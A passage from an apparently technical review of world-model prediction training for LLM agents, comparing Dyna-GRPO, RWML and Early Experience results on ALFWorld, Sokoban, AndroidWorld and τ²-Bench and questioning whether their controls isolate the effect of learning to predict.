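| Search traces | 71.9% | 0.62 | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| Search traces, then GRPO | 79.1% | 0.62 | 87.0% | 0.38 |
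| Search traces, then Dyna-GRPO | 82.5% | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.43 |

The search traces did much better in ALFWorld and about equally well in Sokoban, where DeepSeek-R1's own forecasts were already accurate. They were also about a twelfth as long. We would expect this pattern if real outcomes help most when the teacher can't predict them.

But the forecast scores don't suggest that the agent learned to predict much better. In ALFWorld, the agent trained on search traces had a success rate 19.5 percentage points higher than the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but its forecast score was only 0.03 higher. The search procedure chose actions after seeing where they led, so its traces probably contained better actions, which the agent could have learned to copy. Using only tasks that every teacher solved keeps the tasks the same, but some teachers may still have solved them with better actions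 than others.

It is also unclear whether better forecasts explain Dyna-GRPO's gains. It beat GRPO by 3.4 points in Sokoban and 5.5 in ALFWorld, and its forecasts were somewhat more accurate. But the agent got extra information from the environment during training, which it could use to fix its actions as well as its forecasts. Training an agent on the revised actions while leaving the original, mistaken forecasts in its reasoning could separate these effects. If that agent improved as much, the corrected forecasts wouldn't explain the gain.

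Dyna-GRPO also helped on real phone applications. In AndroidWorld, a 32-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 40.7% of tasks of familiar types after training with Dyna-GRPO, compared with 35.3% after training with GRPO. On tasks of unfamiliar types, the rates were 22.9% and 20.3%.

### What do the comparisons isolate?

Prediction training can improve an agent without teaching it to simulate. The agent also becomes familiar with the environment's wording and commands, and often gets more data or training than the baseline. The most direct control is to train another agent on wrong outcomes. Che and colleagues used outcomes from unrelated steps, and Chen and colleagues used the model's own uncorrected states. Early Experience, Dyna-Think, Dyna-Mind, RWML and WMLLM include no such control.

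RWML has the best control for familiarity and extra data. It trained another agent on the same transitions for the same number of steps, but rewarded it only for using the right format. That agent's success rate was 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% in $\tau^2$-Bench, barely higher than with no training. The paper concludes that RWML's gains come from learning to predict.

This control is weaker than it looks, though, because of how GRPO works. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

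$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Once every response in a group has the right format, the format-only agent gets the same reward for each, so the numerator of $A_i$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. It may therefore have almost stopped learning early in training.

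This is a serious concern because, with the same model and benchmark, Che and colleagues found that coin-flip rewards produced most of the gain that rewards for true observations did. Unlike format rewards, coin-flip rewards still differ between responses in a group, so training keeps changing the model.

However, the language-model judges in the RWML study also gave different rewards to different responses, and the agents trained on those rewards scored no higher than 14.5% in ALFWorld. So the content of the reward mattered in that study, even if the format-only control can't show how much. Training an agent with RWML's reward but with outcomes from unrelated steps would be a better test.

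RWML's effect on the agents' mistakes fits both explanations. The share of invalid or unproductive actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5% in ALFWorld, and the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8% in $\tau^2$-Bench. An agent that can predict an error message has a reason to avoid the action that causes it, but an agent that has only learned the names of the tools will also make fewer invalid calls.

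Zhang and colleagues say they controlled for the amount of training by giving prediction and imitation learning the same number of updates, but the details they give for ALFWorld are hard to reconcile with this. Imitation learning went twice through 21,031 expert actions, or about 42,000 examples. A single pass through the 189,279 predictions covers 4.5 times as many examples, before the model has trained on any expert actions. Unless the prediction stage used much larger batches or only part of the data, it took more updates than imitation learning.

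They also trained the model on the same alternative actions without their outcomes, using direct preference optimisation to teach it to prefer the expert's action to each alternative. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised WebShop success from 47.3% to 53.1%, compared with 58.6% for next-state prediction. The outcomes therefore seem to help. But the comparison may not be fair, because the preference training collapsed after a few dozen steps and the researchers reported its best result from before the collapse.

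The gain from Early Experience also shrank when other researchers tested the method. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, adding next-state prediction to imitation learning raised ALFWorld success from 82.5% to 83.1%, with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the success rates were 43.3% with prediction and 43.7% without. This version trained on predictions and expert actions together, whereas the original taught prediction first. Its imitation baseline in ALFWorld was also stronger than the original one, which left less room for improvement. An agent that has learned good actions from an expert may gain little from also learning the results of bad actions.
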